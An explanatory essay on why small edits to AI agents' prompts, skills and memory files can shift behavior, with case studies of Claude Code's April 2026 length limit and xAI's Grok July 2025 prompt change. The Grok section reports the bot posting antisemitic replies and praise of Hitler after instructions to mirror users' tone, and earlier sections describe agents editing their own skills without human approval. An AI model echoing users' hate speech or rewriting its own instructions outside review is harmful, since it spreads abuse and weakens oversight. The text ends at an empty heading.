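# Why small edits to an agent's prompts and skills can change its behavior a great deal, and how to see what an edit does

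## What a text diff shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps. It reads a request, then calls tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reads their results until it stops. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text for each model call, supplies the tools and runs the loop. Most people who use an agent cannot change the model, so they change the agent's behavior by editing text such as standing instructions, written procedures and notes from earlier sessions. Agents increasingly edit this text too.

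Teams often keep prompt and skill files under version control and review changes to them as they would review code, by reading a text diff. A text diff is a line-by-line list of the words added and removed between two versions of a file. It records every change in wording but shows very little about how the agent's behavior will change. Adding ten words can change what an agent does on tasks that nobody had in mind when writing them, while rewriting a whole page can have no effect.

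### Where the text sits

The system prompt has the widest reach because the model reads these standing instructions on every call, before the user's request. A skill is a reusable instruction file, often called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and reference documents in the same folder. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format for the company's Claude models and describes how the files load in stages. At startup, the harness puts the name and short description of every installed skill into the system prompt. The body stays on disk until the model selects the skill as relevant to the task and opens it. Reference documents load in a later stage, after the body. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* puts the name and description at about 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the body at about 500, and the references at 2,000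 or more.

The effect of an edit to a skill file depends a good deal on which line changes. The model uses the description to decide whether to open the skill, so an edit there affects even sessions that never open it, while an edit to the body affects only sessions that do. In a diff, the two edits look the same apart from the line number.

Memory files carry notes from one session to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds: CLAUDE.md files, which people write, and an "auto memory", which Claude writes from corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both into the context (the text the model has in front of it) at the start of each conversation, but loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, the auto memory's index file. Anthropic warns in the product's documentation that Claude treats these files as context, not enforced configuration, so a line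 in one makes a behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Blocking an action whatever the model decides requires a hook, which is code that the harness itself runs.

### How an agent comes to edit its own text

A self-edit is a change an agent makes to its own prompt, skills, memory or harness, sometimes at a person's request. For example, Anthropic advises users to have Claude write down, in a skill, the approaches that worked and the mistakes it kept making. The company hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

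Some agents edit their skills without being asked. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the manual page for an agent called Hermes, the system prompt tells the agent to record any workflow worth repeating, whether that is a procedure with several steps, a way out of a dead end, or a correction from the user. The agent usually makes an edit through a tool call that contains the old text and the new. A review that runs in the background after a turn can also make such edits. By default, no person approves them. An owner can turn on a gate that holds every write until someone accepts it, but even then the reviewer is offered only a text diff, described as a "full unified diff".

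Researchers have also built agents solely to do the editing. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls this kind of agent an evolution agent. It changes "the operating conditions under which later task agents work", whereas a task agent changes the current project. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the prompt for one such editor, which receives the current SKILL.md with evidence from earlier runs and returns one of five actions (create, update, merge, prune, or leave alone). *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an editing agent usually starts by adding rules of conduct to the system prompt and the long-term memory, such as producing the deliverable early or rechecking the constraints before finishing.

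Self-editing also happens outside laboratories. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Skill Evolution* that more than a third of the commits that revise public skills carry the signature of an AI agent or bot.

### One added line

Wang and colleagues reproduce parts of a revision to note-organizer, a public skill for filing notes. Among other changes, the maintainer added this line:

```diff
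+ - **Must read**: `knowledge/projects/_index.md` (project index)
```

A text diff shows a reviewer which words are new and where they are. The reviewer can also easily guess the intention behind the edit, but the diff doesn't show how the agent will now behave.

The diff doesn't show which tasks the new line will affect. The line surely affects a request to file a new note under the right project. Whether it affects a request to fix a typo in an old note depends on whether the model opens the skill for typos, and then on how it interprets the word "must". The reviewer also can't tell how often the agent will comply. Wang and colleagues gave 16 models the same request, which needed the index, five times each. None of the 80 answers named the index file under the old skill, and 43 did under the revised skill. A rate of 54% is a big effect from a small edit, but a reviewer couldn't tell from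 the wording whether the rate would be 5%, 54% or 100%. Nor does the diff show whether the edit will help. Checking the index helps if it is up to date, but if it is stale, the agent may now misfile notes that it used to file correctly.

Some of the missing information has nothing to do with the model and sits in the rules by which the harness loads files. Anthropic's documentation contains several good cases:

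- Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments out of a CLAUDE.md file before the text reaches the model. A diff can show a whole rewritten paragraph of maintainer's notes, and the effect on the model's input is exactly zero.
- If MEMORY.md already has 200 lines, a line added at the top pushes the last one past the loading limit. The diff shows one addition and no deletion. (When the model itself did the writing, Claude Code tells it to shorten the file, but the write goes through.)
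- Many coding tools share an instruction file called AGENTS.md. By default Claude Code reads it only where it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above. A developer who creates a CLAUDE.local.md with a single private preference therefore switches off the entire shared file for their own sessions.

Anthropic adds that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. An edited instruction can easily contradict one in a file that the edit didn't change and the reviewer didn't open.

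A team has to run the agent to find out what an edit does. A behavioral diff compares what the agent does under the old and the new text on the same tasks. It can compare only the results or also the trajectories, which are the recorded sequences of reasoning, actions and tool results in each run. A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that a team reruns after every edit to find behavior that the edit broke. An ablation removes one part of the text, such as a line of a prompt, and measures what changes. Counterfactual replay restores a recorded situation and runs the agent from there under the edited text. All of these methods require model calls, unlike reading a text diff.

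Several systems that automate self-editing already store the wording of an edit and its results separately. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each edit to a coding agent's harness is one commit with an ordinary file-level diff. The editing agent must also write down which tasks it expects to fix and which it might break, and the next round of runs tests that forecast. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records each adopted edit with the reasons for it and its predicted and observed outcomes, including the bad ones. *Harness-R1* (2026) gives a reason to record results as well as wording. Strong models that edit a harness without rerunning the agent produce changes that look right, but they cannot know whether the changes raise the success rate, and sometimes the changes lower it. A person who has only the diff has much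 the same difficulty telling whether an edit helped.

### Why the size of the text and the size of the effect come apart

The numbers in this part are illustrations. Nobody measured them on an agent.

A text diff doesn't show how close an agent's decision was under the old text, which a reviewer would have to know to predict how much an edit will change the agent's behavior. Suppose that at some point in a task the agent either asks the user a question or guesses and goes ahead. If it asks with probability *p*, the log-odds of asking are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Zero means an even chance, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If an edit adds 1 to the log-odds of asking everywhere, then where the choice was close, at log-odds 0.2, the agent goes from asking 55% of the time to 77%. Where the log-odds were already 6, it goes from 99.75% to 99.91%. The change in probability is more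 than a hundred times larger in the first case, even though the edit shifted the log-odds by the same amount in both.

There is some evidence that text in a model's context affects its behavior along a curve of this shape. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the examples in a prompt as evidence that shifts a model's odds, with each further example counting for a little less than the one before. In its experiments, behavior follows an S-curve, with a sudden change near the threshold. The experiments used worked examples, not instructions, so applying the result to a line in a skill file is a guess, though a reasonable one.

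The second reason is repetition. A harness sends the system prompt with every call, and the body of a skill, once opened, stays in the context for the rest of the session, so the same line affects many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. At 97% per step, that probability falls to 0.97²⁰, or 54%. The drop from 99% to 97% is about 1.1 in log-odds, roughly the same shift as in the example about asking, where it looked harmless at the flat end of the curve.

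This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Although the exact figures will be wrong for any given agent, a reviewer who judges an edit by a single answer is still likely to underestimate its effect on a long task.

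A self-edit also stays in the file and affects later tasks, whereas a badly worded request spoils only one answer. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this persistence. An edit that makes one task in a hundred fail will have caused about ten failures after a thousand tasks, without any one of them standing out.

An edit to an agent's instructions can also affect the edits the agent makes later. For example, an agent might add a rule to its own instructions to keep the skill file short. The rule is sensible and may save tokens, but the agent then makes every further edit under it and leaves out lessons it would otherwise have added to the file. Cai and colleagues construct an extreme theoretical case in which the first self-edit is a real success, but the agent then has no chance of producing another that meets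 the standard for improvement. Their construction proves that such a trap is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

### Ten tasks under two texts

A gain is a task that fails under the old text and passes under the new, and a regression is the reverse. The net change is the number of gains minus the number of regressions, usually given as a share of all tasks. In the table below, the agent runs each of ten invented tasks twice with the old text and once with the new.

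| Task | Old text, first run | Old text, second run | New text | New text against first old run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | no change |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | regression |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass | gain |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | no change |
| 5 | fail | pass | pass | gain |
| 6 | fail | fail | fail | no change |
| 7 | pass | pass | pass | no change |
| 8 | pass | fail | fail | regression |
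| 9 | fail | fail | pass | gain |
| 10 | pass | pass | pass | no change |

The score rises from six tasks in ten to seven, a net change of +10 points, but half the tasks changed result, with three gains and two regressions. An edit with one gain and no regressions would also have produced +10 points, and most people would much rather ship that one. If task 2 is the one where the agent must not delete customer data, its result matters more than the average.

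How much the regressions weigh depends on how good the agent was to begin with. Cai and colleagues split the total effect of an edit into two parts, which in simplified form are

change in expected score = *Z* × (average change where the agent was failing) + (1 − *Z*) × (average change where it was succeeding),

where *Z* is the agent's failure rate under the old text. Say it fails 30% of the time, and an edit lifts the score by 10 points where it was failing and lowers it by 5 where it was succeeding. The total is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5, which is −0.5 points. Whoever wrote the edit in response to failures, and checked it on those failures, saw a clear improvement. The stronger the agent already is, the smaller the loss that cancels such a gain.

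Tasks 5 and 8 have different results in the two columns for the old text. Such differences between runs of the same agent on the same task with the same text are called run-to-run variation. They arise largely because the model draws its words at random from a range of likely ones. One of the three gains and one of the two regressions may therefore be luck. The others are more likely to be real effects, but this is still uncertain, since an agent that passes a task half the time will fail it twice in a row in one case out of four.

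*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied agents that revise their own prompts and keep any revision that scores higher on a small, fixed set of problems. The agents kept accepting revisions even when no large improvement was available, because chance alone kept raising the score. The paper's remedy begins by running both versions on the same problems. The results go into a table much like the one above, which covers only the problems where the versions differ, the gains and regressions.

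### Two questions that are easy to confuse

People who call agents sensitive to small edits can mean two different things.

Some edits change the wording or format of an agent's instructions but not their meaning, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points, swapping a word for a synonym, or moving a heading. A human reader would take the instructions to be the same as before. If the agent's behavior still shifts by more than it normally varies between runs, this is called prompt sensitivity. Any such shift is a fault, because the edit should not have changed the behavior.

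Other short edits do change the meaning. A new rule in a skill is supposed to change behavior, so a large effect is not by itself a sign of a fault. But the edit may also change behavior its author didn't mean to change, because the model reads the new line together with everything else in its context, whatever the task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), which studies skills stored as prompt text, uses separate hidden tests to distinguish updates that don't help on the kind of task they were written for from updates that help there but cause regressions on other kinds.

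Evidence about how a model responds to formatting does not show how broadly it will apply a new rule, or vice versa. Whether or not adding bullet points changes its behavior, a model could apply the rule exactly as far as the author meant or in places where nobody wanted it.

With real edits, it can be hard to say which of the two questions applies. *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026) includes a model patch, which it shows to the language model that revises an agent's memory code. The line in question tells the agent what to save from a conversation:

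```diff
- Extract the key information from the text into several memory units.
+ Extract distinct facts, updates, and preferences from the text into several memory units.
```

This edit can change what the agent saves, even though it reads as a more precise way of putting the same request. If a user spends ten minutes explaining why the team dropped a supplier, the old line has the agent save the explanation as key information. Under the new line, the agent has to decide whether a reason counts as a fact. It might save only "the team no longer uses this supplier" and have no record of the reasons when somebody asks, a month later, whether to take the supplier back.

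## The length limit in Claude Code, April 2026

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a short instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Four days later the company removed the instruction because it had made the agent worse at coding. The main source for this case is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23.

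The instruction was meant to save tokens. On the same day, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the extra text makes the model better at hard problems but uses more output tokens. The engineers had tested the limit internally for several weeks, and the agent had not got worse on any of the evaluations they ran. (An evaluation is a set of scored tasks.) A reviewer reading the diff would also have had little reason to object, since the new text doesn't mention code.

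The wording was probably older than the release. On March 31 Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Code's source code (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). *Steering Behavior Through Prompts*, a chapter-length reading of the leaked code, shows the same two sentences switched on only for Anthropic's employees. In a comment beside them, a programmer claims that they reduce output tokens by about 1.2% compared with a plain request to be concise, and explains that they were restricted to employees "to measure quality impact first". Anthropic's report mentions neither the comment nor the figure.

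### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March. Its engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and tested the agent without them on a broader set of evaluations than they had used before the release. On one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the length limit than without it. Anthropic removed the limit in its next release, on April 20.

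In a line-by-line ablation, the measured effect of a line is the agent's score with the full prompt minus its score with a prompt that lacks only that line. A negative number means that the agent does better without it. Everything else stays the same, which is the advantage over comparing two releases. The release of April 16 brought a new model along with the new text, so a comparison with the week before could not have separated the two. (xAI had used ablation on the prompt of its chatbot Grok in July 2025.)

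Anthropic leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the 3% drop. Its report doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of tasks in it. The drop could be relative or in percentage points. From a score of 60%, a relative drop of 3% leads to 58.2%, and a drop of three points leads to 57%. Anthropic also gives no figure for run-to-run variation, although reliably detecting a three-point drop takes at least hundreds of tasks. It doesn't give the results of the other evaluations either, and some of those may have risen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* both report a 3% drop in quality without mentioning that Anthropic reported it for only one evaluation.

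The more evaluations the engineers run, the more likely it is that at least one will show a drop by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a line is harmless and the engineers run 20 evaluations, each with a 5% chance of showing a drop this large by luck. With one model, the chance that at least one evaluation shows such a drop is 64%. With two models, the chance that at least one evaluation shows it for both is only about 5%, if chance variation in one model's results is independent of the other's. The agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is therefore the best evidence in the report that the effect was real.

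### The cost of ablation, and lines that act together

Piebald's *Claude Code system prompts* (2026), a public tracker, listed more than 110 separate pieces of text in Claude Code's prompt as of the April 17 version, many of which the harness includes only under certain settings. Removing each of 110 pieces in turn and running 500 tasks three times after each removal would take 165,000 agent runs for one model. Much of that work would go out of date when the prompt changed. The tracker covered 157 versions of Claude Code on April 17 and 216 by June 22, nearly one new version a day, though some may not have changed the prompt.

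Even a team that does all these runs will miss some interactions between lines in the prompt. The scores in this table are invented. "The limit" means the length limit, and "the other line" means any other instruction in the prompt.

| Lines in the prompt | Score if the harm needs both lines | Score if either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 70 |
| Only the limit | 70 | 67 |
| Only the other line | 70 | 67 |
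| Both | 67 | 67 |

The ablation starts from the bottom row and removes one line. If the harm needs both lines, removing either one brings the score back to 70. Each line then appears to lower the score by three points, for a total of six, although the real loss is three. If either line alone is enough to cause the harm, removing one changes nothing. An engineer would then conclude that both are harmless, even though removing both would raise the score by three points.

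The usual measure of such an interaction is

interaction = score(both) − score(only the limit) − score(only the other line) + score(neither),

which is zero when the effects simply add up. Here it is −3 if the harm needs both lines and +3 if either is enough. Computing it for every pair among 110 pieces means testing 5,995 pairs, and some interactions involve three lines or more.

Anthropic says that the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't say which changes. If the harm depended on another line in the prompt, the limit could easily have passed weeks of testing in a prompt without that line and then hurt coding quality in the public version.

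The leaked code gives some reason to suspect this. According to *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), the employees' prompt combined the word limits with an instruction to run tests before reporting work as complete. Larger changes also went to a second agent, which tried to break them. Outside users had neither safeguard, and their prompt included the instruction to "be extra concise". The employees' safeguards may have caught mistakes that the limit caused. Piebald's list for April 17 also includes a section asking for brief updates and concise summaries, and a separate 16-token instruction to keep responses short, so adding the limit may have made the agent too brief. Both explanations are conjecture, and the leaked code is at least two weeks older than the release.

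### Why shorter messages could mean worse code

Anthropic's report shows that a score fell, but it doesn't explain how a limit on visible text could affect code, so the explanations below are guesses.

An agent's commentary between tool calls matters because it becomes part of the input for what the model writes next. If the agent writes that a test fails only on an empty list, so the parser is the likely cause, that sentence stays in the context and can guide the next ten steps. Under a 25-word limit, the agent might write only "Test fails, checking parser", and the reason is then missing when it returns to the parser later. The model could have kept its notes in its separate thinking, which the limit doesn't mention, but it is unknown whether it did.

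The model may also have applied the request for brevity more widely than its wording required, and read fewer files or run fewer checks. The limit in Claude Code applied to text that the agent writes, but GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a related problem with text that it reads. If a concise tool response leaves out information the agent needs, the agent makes additional calls.

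The limit may also have made only the final answers worse, without affecting the code. If the unnamed evaluation scored written explanations, a 100-word cap could lower the score by itself. Anthropic's phrase "coding quality" is evidence against this, but its report doesn't describe the scoring.

Engineers could test these explanations by removing the two sentences separately and comparing how many files the agent read, how many tests it ran, and how long its thinking was in each case. The report doesn't include this comparison.

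### Two other faults in the same weeks

Two other changes, both outside the prompt, had already made Claude Code worse. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It restored the old default on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a change that was supposed to clear old thinking once from any session idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing it on every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

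The bug is also relevant to the guesses about the length limit, because it shows that an agent's later steps depend on text from earlier ones, at least when that text is the agent's thinking.

By these dates, the length limit began six days after the bug fix and did not overlap with either fault, but the faults still made its effect hard to see. Users were already complaining when the limit began, so four more days of complaints did not stand out. Each change also affected a different group: people who kept the default effort, people who returned to idle sessions, and everyone whose agent received the new prompt. Anthropic writes that the changes together looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", which was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

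Anthropic's own staff could not easily reproduce the problems. A change in how Claude Code displayed thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and an unrelated internal experiment with message queuing also made it hard to reproduce. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, explained that one setting hid the model's thinking from the screen without affecting the thinking. Users who no longer see any reasoning can't easily tell whether the model is reasoning less.

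Reading the code could have exposed the bug. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The length limit contained no such error for a reviewer to find.

### How much of the trouble came from this line

The complaints about Claude Code mostly had causes other than the length limit, and the 3% fall on one evaluation could be seen as modest. The limit was in the public prompt for only four days, at the end of more than six weeks of trouble, so it can't explain what users reported in March. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, singled out the idle-session bug as the one that matched his own use. He had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's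 audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Lower effort and lost thinking are more natural explanations for these changes than a word limit.

Some complaints may have been due to chance alone. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a Hacker News thread with the same title as Anthropic's report, one user described asking for a plan several times with the same model settings. The first plan was excellent, the next ones were far worse, and a later one was about as good as the first. He had corrected an ambiguity in his request after the first attempt, so this wasn't a clean test, but it shows how easily one person can mistake random variation for a decline in quality.

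The available evidence suggests that the limit probably did modest harm to coding and played a small part in the complaints, but the size of the effect is harder to determine. Anthropic called it "outsized", and a small saving in tokens doesn't justify a 3% fall. Some changes could also have been larger than the average, since the report doesn't give the gains and regressions behind it.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

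Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line ablations. Any change that might trade intelligence for something else would also get a soak period (time in limited use before wider release) and a gradual rollout. The company built new tools for reviewing prompt changes and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model. It also said more of its staff would use the exact public build, which addresses the difference between the employees' prompt and everyone else's.

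One commenter in the Hacker News thread asked why the additional quality evaluations that Anthropic had promised after an earlier incident, in September 2025, had not caught the length limit. The report doesn't explain why. InfoQ also relays a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user objected to the phrase "short and concise", which is closer to the separate 16-token instruction on Piebald's list than to the word limits, so the user may well have found an instruction that Anthropic never claimed to have removed.

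A July conversation provides some evidence of how the new controls work in practice. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improved the output. Cat Wu of Anthropic replied, "We don't have complete confidence." She described a suite of external evaluations, a larger internal one, and a growing set of behavioral evaluations based on user complaints, such as the agent stopping partway to ask whether it should continue. A designated owner must approve every change to the system prompt, and different models now have different prompts. These practices are consistent with the promises made in April, but neither Wu nor her colleague said how many harmful edits the checks had stopped.

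In the same month, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported a far larger edit. The company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It had found requests in which the system prompt, skills and user gave conflicting instructions, and concluded that newer models could do without many of the rules. But its engineers had measured no harm from the length limit before release either. The July result is stronger evidence only to the extent that the evaluations have become better at detecting such losses, and Anthropic has not published figures showing how much they have improved.

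## The instructions that changed Grok, July 2025

Anyone who read the diff of Claude Code's system prompt could see the length limit. Nine months earlier, a change to the surrounding code had added about 190 words of instructions to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, but the prompt file that xAI published did not contain them. Users can call Grok into a thread on the social network X by typing "@grok" in a post. The instructions were live for about 16 hours on July 7 and 8, 2025, and during that time Grok's X account posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler.

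### Two changes, 31 hours apart

xAI changed Grok's instructions twice that week. The first change was public. On Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 PM Eastern time, the company added several lines to the system prompts it publishes on GitHub, according to the Verge article *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. One line told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well.

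The second change was not public. xAI says that a code update added older instructions to the bot's prompt at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7 (2 AM Tuesday Eastern). That was 31 hours after the first change. Lawler points out in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that these instructions are separate from the lines added a day earlier.

Reports date "the update" differently, partly because they mean different events. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) gives July 4, which PolitiFact identifies as the day Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) dates the published prompt lines to Sunday evening. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates the same lines to Monday,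 citing Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI. Time zones don't explain the difference, since 7:01 PM Eastern on Sunday was still Sunday in universal time. Hansen may have meant the day the live bot began using the lines, but that is a guess.

xAI removed the public line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. Both sets of instructions were therefore probably in the live prompt together for part of July 8.

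### What the bot posted

Besides praising Hitler, the bot called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. According to CBS News, Grok also wrongly identified a person as "Cindy Steinberg". It admitted the mistake several times but went on making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes later in the same conversation. After brief testing, the Anti-Defamation League said the latest version was reproducing terms that antisemites and extremists often use, as quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025).

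xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 PM Pacific on July 8. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*.

### xAI's explanation

Late on Friday, July 11, xAI posted an apology and a technical account on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the post at length, and a web page called *groks instructies* reproduces it with the full list of instructions. xAI says the cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot, not the language model. According to xAI, the update reactivated instructions that the company no longer used, and the code appended them to the prompt.

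There were eleven lines, six general and five under the heading "Formatting". Several were routine instructions to reply in the language of the post, say when guessing, and not promise users any action. Others were more provocative, with one describing Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects) and another as "extremely skeptical".

xAI ran ablations on the instructions and named three lines as responsible:

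- one saying that Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one telling it to work out the tone, context and language of a post and to match them in its answer;
- one telling it to answer as a person would and hold the reader's interest, without repeating information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to set aside its "core values" in some cases to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce leanings that users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. The company blames the line about tone in particular, saying it made the bot put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

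A reviewer looking for dangerous lines by reading the prompt would probably have picked "maximally based" and "extremely skeptical", but neither was among the three lines xAI named. Two of those three were under "Formatting", where a reviewer is likely to skim. The "extremely skeptical" line also told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, but that part was hardly new, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a similar warning in a prompt update from two months before. The lines xAI didn't name are not necessarily harmless, because removing one line at a time can miss overlapping effects, and xAI doesn't say whether it also removed lines in combination.

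### How a line about tone can spread hate speech

The line about tone tells the model to take its tone from the post it is answering. This is ordinary advice for a social media account, since someone who jokes should get a joke back and someone in mourning should get a sober answer. But it makes the model's behavior depend on who is posting. A model that follows the line would answer a question about tomatoes in a friendly way and a string of antisemitic jokes with something close to another antisemitic joke. The word "context" adds to the risk, because a model could take it to cover the assumptions that the people in a thread share as well as their mood.

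The line about replying like a human has a similar effect. In a hostile thread, a correction or a refusal is seldom the most engaging reply, and it sounds like a machine wrote it. The request not to repeat information may have made the problem worse, though xAI doesn't claim this. A bot that can't restate a post has to add something, and in a thread full of slurs the obvious thing to add is something more extreme than the last post.

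Each reply then becomes part of the thread, so if a user answers and calls the bot again, the model reads its own earlier reply among the posts whose tone it is supposed to reflect. This would help explain why Grok kept returning to "Steinberg" after admitting its mistake.

There is some outside evidence that Grok copies hostile users. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three annotators read every one. Toxic language rarely came unprompted and mostly followed either a request to play a character or hostile language from a user, which Grok then imitated. In one thread, a user swore at Grok, and it gave a factual but profanity-filled answer about muscle proteins in boiling water. But this collection probably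 missed the worst of July 8. The classifier found no identity attacks in the seven months, and according to the paper, X may have removed the most serious failures before anyone could collect them.

### The same text with different inputs

An edit's average effect is a weighted sum of its effects on each kind of input the agent receives, where the weights are each kind's share of the traffic. Those shares don't depend on how the edit is worded.

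As a hypothetical example, suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from an extremist thread, and that the added lines raise the rate of extremist replies in those threads from zero to 30% and change nothing elsewhere. Then 3 in 10,000 of the bot's replies would be extremist. A team that tested the new prompt once on each of 500 randomly chosen requests would have only a 14% chance of seeing one. If the bot wrote 100,000 replies a day, the public would see about 30 extremist replies a day.

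Then people notice, and some come to provoke the bot. If extremist threads rise to 5% of requests, the bot posts 1,500 such replies a day under the same instructions. Something like this may have happened on July 8, since xAI says it switched the bot off because of "increased abusive usage."

xAI says that before a release it tests the bot's prompt against "the distribution of personas on X". Such a test is a good way to estimate average behavior. It is a poor way to find a fault that appears only with a small group of users, because a representative sample contains few of them. To find this one, a tester would have had to include extremist threads on purpose, and far more of them than their share of the traffic.

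The bot also receives input through its tools. Willison (2025) relays xAI's account of a later fault in Grok 4, a newer model. Users asked for its surname, which is not a hostile question. Grok 4 had none, so it searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme from the results.

### Comparing the prompt that the model receives

xAI already had controls on its prompts. On May 14, 2025, someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, and the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. Afterwards xAI promised checks so that nobody could modify the prompt without review, and it began to publish its system prompts. But a review of the prompt file doesn't cover code that adds text to the prompt later, and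 that was how the July instructions got in.

Willison (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He called the company's manual process for publishing them inadequate and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

The public file also led people to blame the wrong edit. On July 9, before xAI gave its explanation, Michigan Public reported that Grok's behavior appeared to stem from the weekend's line about politically incorrect claims. This was a sensible conclusion, since outsiders could see no other relevant change. But if xAI's account is right, deleting that line would have left all eleven older instructions in place.

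Besides the prompt file, the model receives the thread itself and any blocks of text that the code adds. A diff of the source files covers only the parts that somebody wrote down as prompt text. A diff of the assembled prompt compares the complete text that the model receives from the old release and from the new one, for the same thread. For the July 7 update it would have looked roughly like this:

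```diff
  [system prompt file, unchanged]
+ Avoid stating the obvious or simple reactions.
+ Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response.
+ Do not provide any links or citations in the response.
+ [eight more lines]
  [the thread to answer, unchanged]
```

To compare the prompts that two releases produce, a team keeps a set of sample requests and has both releases assemble a prompt for each, without calling the model. This takes little compute, but the team has to do it for every release, including those that change only code. The samples may miss the prompt that matters, since ten settings that each switch one block of text on or off allow 1,024 possible prompts. A team can also record the prompts that the live system sends and raise an alarm when an unfamiliar block appears, though by then users have already been exposed to it. The same comparison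 would show the effects of Claude Code's rules for loading files.

Even this diff doesn't show what the model will do with the text, but it might have been enough in Grok's case. A reviewer who expected a routine code update and found eleven new instructions would have had good reason to stop the release, even without knowing what the instructions would do.

xAI says that it deleted the instructions, tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had set it off, and added monitoring and checks before release. It doesn't describe those checks. Nor does it explain whether the code update of July 7 skipped the usual tests or passed them. The letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published asks much the same about the July release, and also what xAI had done to keep its promise from May.

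### How far to trust the explanation

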